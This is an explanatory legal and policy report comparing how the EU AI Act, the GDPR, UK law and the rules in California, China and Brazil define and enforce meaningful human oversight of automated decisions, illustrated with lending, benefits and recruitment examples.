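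| Question | Headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | Risk scenarios; interventions triggered by an alert |
| Who is the human? | "Designated persons"; review of oversight assignments; overload and conflict |
| What may that person do? | Disregard, override or reverse an output; move the system to a safe state |
| When do they act? | Reaction timeframe; continuous monitoring; retrospective review |
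| What proves that they did? | Documentation; testing for automation bias |

The draft also has a section on cases where nobody could intervene in real time, as with emergency braking. Another section covers oversight measures that a provider leaves to the deployer, and includes limits related to "residual risk", the risk that remains after other safeguards. Those limits could make it harder for a provider to sell a poorly designed system and expect the deployer's staff to catch its mistakes.

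The longest passage on a single use covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. One of its headings is "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which means a person must review every match. By contrast, the two headings on automation bias share one page with several others.

Inspectors will also depend on the companion standard on logging for the records they need.

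International standards are less closely tied to the AI Act. The standards organizations ISO and IEC use "controllability" to mean that a person or another external agent can intervene in how a system works. Their technical specification, TS 8200, covers how control passes from the system to the agent taking over, what resources the handover uses and how to test it. Since the agent taking over may be another machine, a system can be controllable in this sense without being under human control.

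The same bodies are preparing ISO/IEC 42105, which is specifically about human oversight. As a guidance document, it will contain recommendations rather than requirements. The German enquiry on it ended in February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). The Luxembourg status list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still showed it as in development that July.

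ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation sets AI policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and audits itself. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) shows that it went out as a draft European standard in January 2026. This could mislead buyers, because a European standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it, and the Commission has already rejected this one for the quality management duty.

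The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a voluntary framework that any organisation can use. It recommends defining, assessing and documenting how people oversee an AI system, and having a way to override the system or switch it off if it behaves outside its intended use. Each organisation decides how quickly someone must act and how much error is acceptable.

### Who settles questions of rights

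A technical clause in a standard can determine how well a law protects people. Suppose a standard let an oversight design pass if reviewers caught seven in ten planted errors. The committee that wrote it would have accepted that three in ten wrong refusals might get through, although no legislator had voted for that figure. In a September 2025 letter opening an inquiry, the European Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about AI systems as well as technical ones.

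The inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It also relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The first, from 2016, treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and the second, from 2024, found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. If the standards are law, the group argued, the public should know who employs the experts, which clients the consultants represent and what the minutes contain.

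The Commission replied that the work needs industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also pointed to a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey is some evidence against industry dominance, but outsiders cannot easily check it, because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients.

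The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that there was therefore no overriding public interest in releasing minutes or experts' contributions. It also said that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The public can comment during the enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices.

Public institutions keep the final say over standards. Legislators wrote Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and the Act prevails where a standard defines a term differently. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard or write its own common specifications instead. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

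On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) states that the standards undergo meaningful review before the Commission approves them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

Her decision clears the Commission's conduct but does not fully answer the objection. The Commission accepts that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the drafters followed the procedure and the text meets the law. It could reject a standard that omitted the power to override an output, but it would have more trouble rejecting one with a lenient reaction time, because Article 14 gives no figure for it. Rejecting a standard would also cause further delay, and a 2026 amendment has already pushed the Act's full effect back to 2028,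 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators who care about a particular threshold should therefore put it in the law.

### Certifying a procedure that does not work

When a human control standard fails, it is usually because organizations can be certified for having a procedure without anyone measuring whether it catches errors. Suppose two benefits offices have the same written policy, training course and approval button. A tester puts 50 wrongly flagged claims into each office's queue. Caseworkers in the first office find 45 of them, and caseworkers in the second find 5. An auditor who looked only at the policy, the training records and the signatures would pass both offices.

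Management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are especially prone to this problem, because the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well a particular reviewer does the job. A company can set itself demanding targets under such a standard, but a customer cannot tell from the certificate alone whether it did.

The difference can come down to one clause. Compare two hypothetical versions:

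- "The organisation shall maintain a procedure for human review of flagged claims."
- "Every three months, the organisation shall add at least 50 claims with known errors to the normal queue, without telling reviewers which they are. It shall record how many errors reviewers correct, and suspend automatic payment stops if they correct fewer than 40."

An auditor can check the first by reading a document. The second produces a result that could show the review is failing, and specifies what must happen if it is. The figure of 40 is a judgement about acceptable harm, so a public authority should set it or at least approve it.

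In its request, the Commission calls for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", where applicable. But under its checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the organisation using it. This fits the AI Act's origins in product safety law, but it means a provider can test its screen on volunteers who have ten minutes per claim, then sell the system to an office whose caseworkers have 2.8 minutes. A standard could help an inspector spot the mismatch by requiring the provider to publish the time per claim used in its tests.

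## Deciding whether a person really took the decision

Data protection law deals with individual decisions, such as a refused loan or a stopped benefit. The person affected can complain to a regulator or go to court, and the outcome often depends on whether a member of staff was meaningfully involved. Organisations have a reason to overstate what their staff do, because under most of these laws the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a reviewer was meaningfully involved.

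### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if:

- an organisation makes a decision about a person;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to assess or predict something about someone);
- the decision has a legal effect on that person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

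Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention. A film recommendation would not normally have either kind of effect.

The EU's Court of Justice treats the rule as a prohibition, even though the wording suggests a right that people have to invoke. An organisation can therefore break the rule even if nobody objects. The rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. These exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

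An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must include suitable safeguards. A claimant at the hypothetical benefits office might therefore have to check the benefits statute, not the GDPR, to find out who will reconsider a refusal.

A person can consider a case before or after the decision is made, with different legal consequences. If a caseworker properly considers a claim before the office refuses it, Article 22 does not apply to the refusal. Reconsidering the claim afterwards, at the claimant's request, is a remedy for a decision a machine has already made. A lender can comply without anyone reading applications beforehand, as long as one of the exceptions applies and someone competent reviews the decision when an applicant asks.

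### Who counts as a reviewer

The GDPR does not define human involvement. The usual reference is a set of guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines warn organisations against fabricating human involvement to avoid Article 22. They require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. When an applicant asks for a review after the decision, those data include anything new the applicant has sent in.

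The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), developed similar criteria while the UK still applied the EU's wording. A peer quoted them in a House of Lords debate on police technology (Parallel Parliament, *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill Debate*, 2021). Under these criteria, reviewers had to check the system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely, and they needed "authority and competence" to go against it. They also had to weigh the recommendation, not just confirm that the system had produced it.

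The employer must also ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect, according to *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, from the legal directory Chambers. If a system emails rejections at midnight and a recruiter reads the list the next morning, the recruiter can only offer a remedy.

The ICO has applied the test to recruitment software that scores how well candidates fit a job. Human involvement is meaningful if a recruiter considers the score alongside other evidence and then decides on each candidate. But the recruiter must do this for every candidate, "not just those who score highly". Many employers would find this hard, because they buy the software so that staff can skip the low scorers. The ICO also rejects the argument that people were involved because managers and psychologists helped design the scoring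 model. Although their work affects every decision, they have not considered any particular candidate.

Courts have also examined whether the staff said to have taken a decision really took it. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had taken the decisions. The court found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. An organisation that relies on a human reviewer should therefore expect to have to prove what the reviewer knew and did.

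None of these authorities sets a minimum time per case or a maximum rate of agreement with the machine. That makes sense, because a clerk may need ten seconds to see that an applicant is under 18 and an hour to understand a self-employed applicant's accounts. A compliance officer therefore can't rely on meeting a target to show that a person really took the decision.

### When a score is itself the decision

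Many organisations buy scores from someone else. In Germany, a credit agency called SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the result to banks. After a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, she asked SCHUFA for her data and an explanation. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

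The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

The ruling closed a gap in the protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had a right to an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had to give her only the ordinary information about her data.

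A credit agency's compliance now depends partly on how its customers use its scores. If one bank automatically refuses applicants with low scores and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the same score may count as a decision at the first bank but not at the second. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 would have to find out how much weight each customer gives its scores, and clerks may not do what the contract promises.

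The Court did not define "strongly". It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when a lender calculates the score itself. The gap that concerned the Court does not arise in that case, because one company is responsible for both the score and the decision. But the Court defined "decision" broadly, and the effect on the applicant is the same. A cautious lender would assume that its own score could count as the decision if its staff almost always follow it.

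### What the applicant can find out

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. The Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check found her credit insufficient.

The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, concisely and in a form they can understand. An algorithm or another complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be acceptable.

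A lender might tell a refused applicant, "You scored 540 and needed 600. Two missed payments in the past year took off 80 points. Without them, we would have approved the loan." The applicant can act on this explanation. If the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, the applicant knows what to correct and a reviewer knows what to check.

The agency also invoked trade secrets. Under the ruling, an organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't have a rule that trade secrets always prevail.

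An explanation of the system's decision helps the reviewer as well as the applicant. If a lender cannot explain why its system refused someone, the clerk reviewing the refusal probably cannot judge whether it was right.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. As of early December 2026, the change was not law.

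The Commission wanted to describe when organisations may take automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, read this as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a conditional permission. The list of conditions stayed the same, so part of the dispute is about emphasis. But a court deciding a doubtful case may start from a different presumption if the article begins with a permission.

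In practice, the proposal would change when an automated decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. Under the 2018 guidelines, the decision is not necessary if the organisation could achieve the same purpose in a less intrusive way, so a bank that could employ clerks to read applications may struggle to use the contract exception. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter that a person could have made the decision.

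Governments first resisted and then accepted part of the change:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission proposed the new wording |
| February 2026 | A first compromise among governments left out the change to Article 22 |
| April 2026 | A second compromise restored the clarification on contracts but kept the prohibition |
| June 2026 | A draft negotiating mandate kept both |
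| October 2026 | The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its position on the package |

EDRi welcomed the February version in *The Digital Omnibus* as a step in the right direction. The reversal came two months later, after several governments had asked for a text that kept the "rights-based nature" of the article, according to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026). The compromise text put the clarification on contracts into the preamble.

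The preamble in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026) states that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the less intrusive one. Because this test compares only automated methods, arguing that a clerk would have been less intrusive would no longer help an applicant.

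The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, which wants further simplification, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in the Parliament have paused because its largest political group is split. Opponents are still campaigning. On 19 November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league (LDH) appealed to legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

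A lender in the EU should therefore not build its process around the looser contract exception yet. Even if the change passes, the lender will have to offer human intervention after the decision, so it will still need some reviewers who meet the 2018 conditions.

### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

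The Act itself defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling. As in the EU, the rules apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

The main difference is that an EU organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it can automate a significant decision. A British one can usually go ahead, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

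Slaughter and May points out in *New ICO guidance on ADM* that stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data. In the benefits office, a fraud score based on income records could fall under the permissive rule, but one that used a claimant's medical history would need explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest.

In January 2025, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones argued in Parliament that the bill should also cover "predominantly automated" decisions (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Baroness Jones, for the government, had maintained that such decisions involve meaningful human oversight by their nature. Clement-Jones replied that nobody could be sure of this when the bill did not clearly define meaningful human involvement. His objection is persuasive because, if a machine does 95 per cent of the work, the person's remaining 5 per cent might be a careful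 judgement or just a click.

The Act still does not fully define meaningful involvement, but a minister can make regulations specifying what does or does not count. While the law was still a bill, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that a government could use this power to waive restrictions where people cannot practicably influence a new technology. A minister could also use the power to exclude token reviews, for example by requiring reviewers to read the applicant's documents.

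For now, organisations have the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published for consultation on 31 March. According to *Automated decision making*, by the London law firm Wiggin, the ICO proposes to define "decision" broadly, to cover a conclusion or outcome. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. A broad definition could still lead them to a similar result.

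In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Since the law changed, a British employer that wrongly believes its recruiters take the decisions may no longer be breaking a prohibition, but it is probably failing to give rejected candidates the information and review that the law requires.

### California, China and Brazil

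Among binding rules, California's regulations on automated decision-making technology define human involvement in the most detail. The state's privacy regulator adopted them in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The regulations apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

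- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These conditions are close to the European ones of competence, relevant data and authority, but they are in the regulations, so a Californian business can't dismiss them as advice. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, which would have included many scores that staff weigh with other evidence. The regulator dropped that wording, leaving Californians with much the same gap that worried Clement-Jones.

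If nobody qualifies as involved, the business must tell people in advance that it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and let them opt out. It usually doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person with the authority to overturn the decision.

When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, entitles them to demand an explanation and to refuse to let the organisation decide by automated means alone. However, the law doesn't define how much a person must do before a decision stops being automated. An organisation could respond to a refusal by having an employee sign the same result, and the law's text would give the affected person little basis for a challenge.

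Brazil's 2018 data protection law gave people the right to have "a natural person" review decisions based solely on automated processing. That December, before the law took effect, a presidential measure removed those words, which left a right to review but no requirement that a person carry it out. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing that it would harm the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, and affect credit analysis. Congress let the veto stand.

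Brazilians therefore still have a right to a review, but the law does not expressly require a human to carry it out. A lender could run the application through a second model and send the applicant the result. This might catch a data entry error, but it would be less likely to catch a circumstance that neither model has a field for, such as a gap in income while the applicant cared for a dying parent.

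| | What triggers the duty? | Who is the human? | What may they do? | When do they act? | What proves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Someone with authority and competence, under the guidelines | Change the decision | After it, on request | The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| UK | Much the same | Much the same, under the regulator's guidance | Change the decision | After it, on request | Much the same |
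| California | Automated approval or denial of loans, housing, education, work or healthcare | Someone who can interpret the output | Overturn the decision | On appeal, if the business offers one instead of an opt-out | A risk assessment |
| China | An automated decision with a major effect on rights and interests | Not specified | Not specified | After the person refuses a solely automated decision | An impact assessment, kept for at least three years |
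| Brazil | A solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Need not be human | Not specified | After the decision, on request | No record required, but the regulator may audit for discrimination if a firm withholds its criteria as secret |

The rules are weakest on evidence that a reviewer examined the case. Californian and Chinese businesses must assess a system's risks, but an assessment written before launch can't prove that a particular reviewer later read the file. In the EU and the UK, the general duty to demonstrate compliance could require such evidence, although neither law specifies what a log of the review must contain.

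### Control, authority and a right to challenge

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined whether these protections are enough. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions. The committee concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for involvement to be meaningful. A reviewer should be well informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

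Independence is harder to meet as a condition than authority or competence. A clerk may be entitled to overturn a refusal and know how to do it, but if the screen opens with "HIGH RISK" in red, everything the clerk reads afterwards may seem to confirm it. A lender could have the clerk record a provisional view before seeing the score. This would take longer, so the lender would have to decide whether to do it for every application or only for those near the threshold.

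The committee also criticised technology companies for passing liability to organisations that use their systems but are often less able to identify the risks. A small lender that buys a scoring system may not know which applicants the system misjudges, so it cannot train its clerks to look for them. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and prior approval for high-risk uses. The deadline for the government's reply has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

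In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) turned the committee's point into three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser to a British government department, was writing in a personal capacity. Controllability requires that someone can intervene in practice, with enough information and time and an understanding of how the system fails. Authority requires that the reviewer has real permission and practical power to act on their own judgement. A decision is contestable if the person affected can find out that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge the decision, and take the challenge to a body that can correct it.

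Crick argues that human involvement has to pass all three. Otherwise, an organisation may have delegated the decision to the machine while appearing to keep it. EU and UK laws work differently. If a reviewer has enough control and authority, the decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions, and the applicant loses the special right to contest it.

This has some logic, since people have long had to accept human decisions they could not appeal. But a clerk who reads every file carefully can still rely on a faulty score, and the applicant may be the only person who knows the data are wrong. Drafters can avoid this problem by giving people a right to reasons and a review whenever a score contributed to the decision, however much a human was involved. Applicants may already have such a right under another law, for example one that lets them appeal a refused benefit.

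### A clerk with less than a minute per refusal

Suppose a lender's system approves good applications automatically and sends proposed refusals to a clerk. The clerk confirms 98 of every 100, spending less than a minute on each, and overturns the other two. The lender's policy is that "a person makes every decision to refuse credit".

As with the fraud scores in the benefits office, a high rate of agreement with the system doesn't show whether the clerk really took the decision. A clerk who overrides the system twice may have caught its only two mistakes or may have missed ten others.

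The time spent on each file is more informative. A clerk can read a score and a short list of reasons in under a minute, but probably not three months of bank statements. An investigator should check which documents the clerk opened, and compare the time spent on the 98 confirmations with the time spent on the two reversals. If the reversals took 15 minutes each, the clerk can review a file properly but does so only when it looks odd at first glance. If they took 40 seconds each, the clerk may be applying a simple rule, such as approving anyone who has banked with the lender for ten years.

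The two reversals show that the clerk has some authority, but not that the clerk considered the other 98 applicants, each of whom has a separate claim.

**In the EU**, a regulator would probably treat the 98 refusals as solely automated. The clerk has authority and perhaps competence, but has not considered all the relevant data. The lender would then need an exception. It could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, though that argument is uncertain under the current wording, or it could obtain explicit consent. It would also have to offer a proper review to anyone who asked. If the score came from an outside agency, the agency would probably be making an automated decision too, because the lender follows the score 98 times in 100. The AI Act's separate oversight duty for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, would not depend on whether the refusals were solely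 automated.

**In the UK**, the finding would probably be the same, but the consequences would be milder. The lender could carry on automating refusals if it used no sensitive data. It would have to tell applicants about the decision and give them a way to respond, reach a human reviewer and contest the result. A lender that relied on its clerk and omitted these steps would be breaking the law.

**In California**, the case may fall outside the regulations. The state's privacy law exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law that generally applies to loans for personal or household purposes. A florist who applies as a sole trader for a loan to buy a business van could still be protected. In the florist's case, the clerk would probably not meet the requirement to analyse other relevant information, so the lender would have to give advance notice, an explanation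 on request, and either an opt-out or a human appeal.

California's definition covers loan approvals as well as refusals. The lender approves good applications with nobody involved, so for loans the regulations cover, it is using automated decision-making technology whatever the clerk does. An applicant who gets a loan may still want to challenge its terms, for instance if an error in their credit record led the system to offer 14 per cent interest instead of 9.

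To fix this, the lender can either have clerks properly review each proposed refusal or, where the law allows, accept that the system makes the decisions and spend its money on explanations and appeals. At ten minutes per file, 200 reviews a day would take a little over 33 hours, or five clerks working seven hours each. If one refused applicant in ten appealed and each appeal took 30 minutes, appeals would take ten hours a day, or two clerks. Relying on appeals is cheaper, but it depends on applicants knowing that they can appeal, and it leaves the other 180 with a decision that nobody has checked.

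## Building and staffing oversight under the EU AI Act

A lender's scoring system remains subject to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems even when proper human review takes the lender's refusals outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. An organisation must therefore determine whether its system is high-risk before it can know what the provider must build and whom the deployer must put in charge.

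### Is the system high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, a closed list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

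The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission aimed to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*.

Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as it appears in the instructions, contracts and sales material. A provider can't rely on terms of service that exclude recruitment if it advertises the product with a picture of a ranked shortlist of candidates. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. Employers can easily miss this. Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a hiring tool may be high-risk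 even if a person makes the final decision.

A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that does only one of these limited tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
- improving the result of work a person has finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in it;
- detecting departures from earlier decisions, such as a change in how a teacher marks, as long as the system does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review;
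- preparing for an assessment, such as looking up the relevant law.

The draft defines "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to consider what went into the original assessment as well as the system's output. Apart from this, human involvement matters to the exemption only as evidence that the system's task is limited enough to qualify. The provider itself judges whether the system qualifies, but must document that judgement and register the system.

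Most software that evaluates job applicants will not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific recommendation about a case as merely preparatory. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, and predicting how well someone will do a job is profiling. A provider cannot avoid this by splitting the product into separate modules for reading CVs, matching them to the vacancy and ranking them, because the Commission would assess the modules in combination, as it would AI agents that work together.

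An employer can unintentionally become a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. A personnel department that sets up a general-purpose assistant for this would have to meet the design duties itself. The assistant's original provider would have to supply documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

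### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a recruiter using a CV-screening tool might sort applicants by score and never look past the first page of results.

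Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. A provider can build them into the system, for instance by blocking a rejection until a recruiter has opened the file. It can also specify measures for the deployer, such as a limit on how long anyone reviews files without a break. The European Commission's *Article 14* then lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

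Overseers need to understand the system's capabilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults. It is more useful for a recruiter to know that the tool misreads two-column CVs, or that it normally shortlists 20 per cent of applicants, than to know that its overall accuracy is 92 per cent. A recruiter who knows the normal rate can notice when the tool shortlists only 3 per cent one day.

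The system must enable overseers to "remain aware" of **automation bias**, the possibility that they rely on its output too much. It doesn't have to prevent the bias, so a provider could argue that an on-screen warning is enough. But a recruiter who sees the same warning 200 times a week will probably stop reading it.

A recruiter overseeing an AI system that scores job applicants has to interpret its output. A score of 70 might mean that an applicant meets 70 per cent of the listed requirements, ranks above 70 per cent of the other applicants, or has a 70 per cent chance of being someone whom past recruiters would have shortlisted. The recruiter should treat these very differently. The last, for instance, carries over any prejudice those past recruiters had.

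Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing matters most when the output has already taken effect. If a hiring tool has emailed a rejection, for example, someone needs to be able to reopen the application. The provider can build this function into the tool, but only the employer can authorize recruiters to use it without asking a manager.

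Overseers must be able to intervene or to halt the system "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. If a CV-screening tool stops halfway through a batch, it may have rejected some applicants and left others waiting without anyone knowing. A safe halt would stop all outgoing messages, keep every application and pass the unfinished ones to a recruiter.

This list does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. A system that runs by default while a person monitors it (a human "on the loop") can comply. Article 14 also does not set a reaction time or a maximum number of cases per overseer.

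### Whom the deployer must put in charge

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not define these words, so deployers have to work out what they mean for each job. In recruitment, competence would include knowing what the vacancy requires, and training would cover how the tool fails. A recruiter has authority if they can shortlist a low-scoring applicant without asking permission. Support could mean enough time, a colleague to cover absences, and a manager who doesn't treat every stopped batch as lost output.

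The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's performance. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A deployer whose Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about people, including job applicants, must tell them that it is using the system.

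The Act has a separate rule on "AI literacy", which legislators softened in 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The training requirement for overseers did not change, so an employer can't use the softer rule to excuse a recruiter who has never learned how the tool works.

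### Two people for a biometric match

The strictest human control requirement in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. It puts people in the loop by barring the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If they judge independently, both will confirm about one false match in 100. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in ten, and the organisation pays a second salary without gaining any accuracy. Real results would probably fall in between, because a face that closely resembles the wanted person's is likely to fool both checkers.

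EU or national law can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the safeguard where people most need it. Police who search recorded footage still may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. They also generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority for a targeted search for a suspect, within 48 hours at the latest.

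### The new dates and what else changed

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed them. The European Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

| Date | What applies |
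|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the disclosure duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for products, so the delays are sixteen and twelve months. The postponement covers hiring tools, since employment is in Annex III, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists it among the postponed areas. Some press reports in August 2026 wrongly said that the high-risk rules had just begun to apply to these tools. Employers still have to comply with the GDPR during the delay.

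According to the preamble, legislators postponed the date mainly because the technical standards that providers need were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. Keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs more than the legislators thought justified.

The amendment left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone, but other changes affect how far they reach:

- **Older systems.** A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. It is enough that the provider lawfully supplied one unit of the same type and model in time. A private employer could therefore buy an unchanged CV tool in 2029 and owe neither duty, if the first customer received it in November 2027.
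- **Products.** By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already protects people equally well. It can then limit several of the Act's requirements for those products, including Article 14.
- **Machinery.** AI in machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission has to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028. They must reflect the Act's design requirements, which include human oversight, but Article 26 is not among the provisions to be carried over. A factory might have a machine with a good stop control and no duty under the AI Act to assign a trained person to it.
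- **Safety components.** Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

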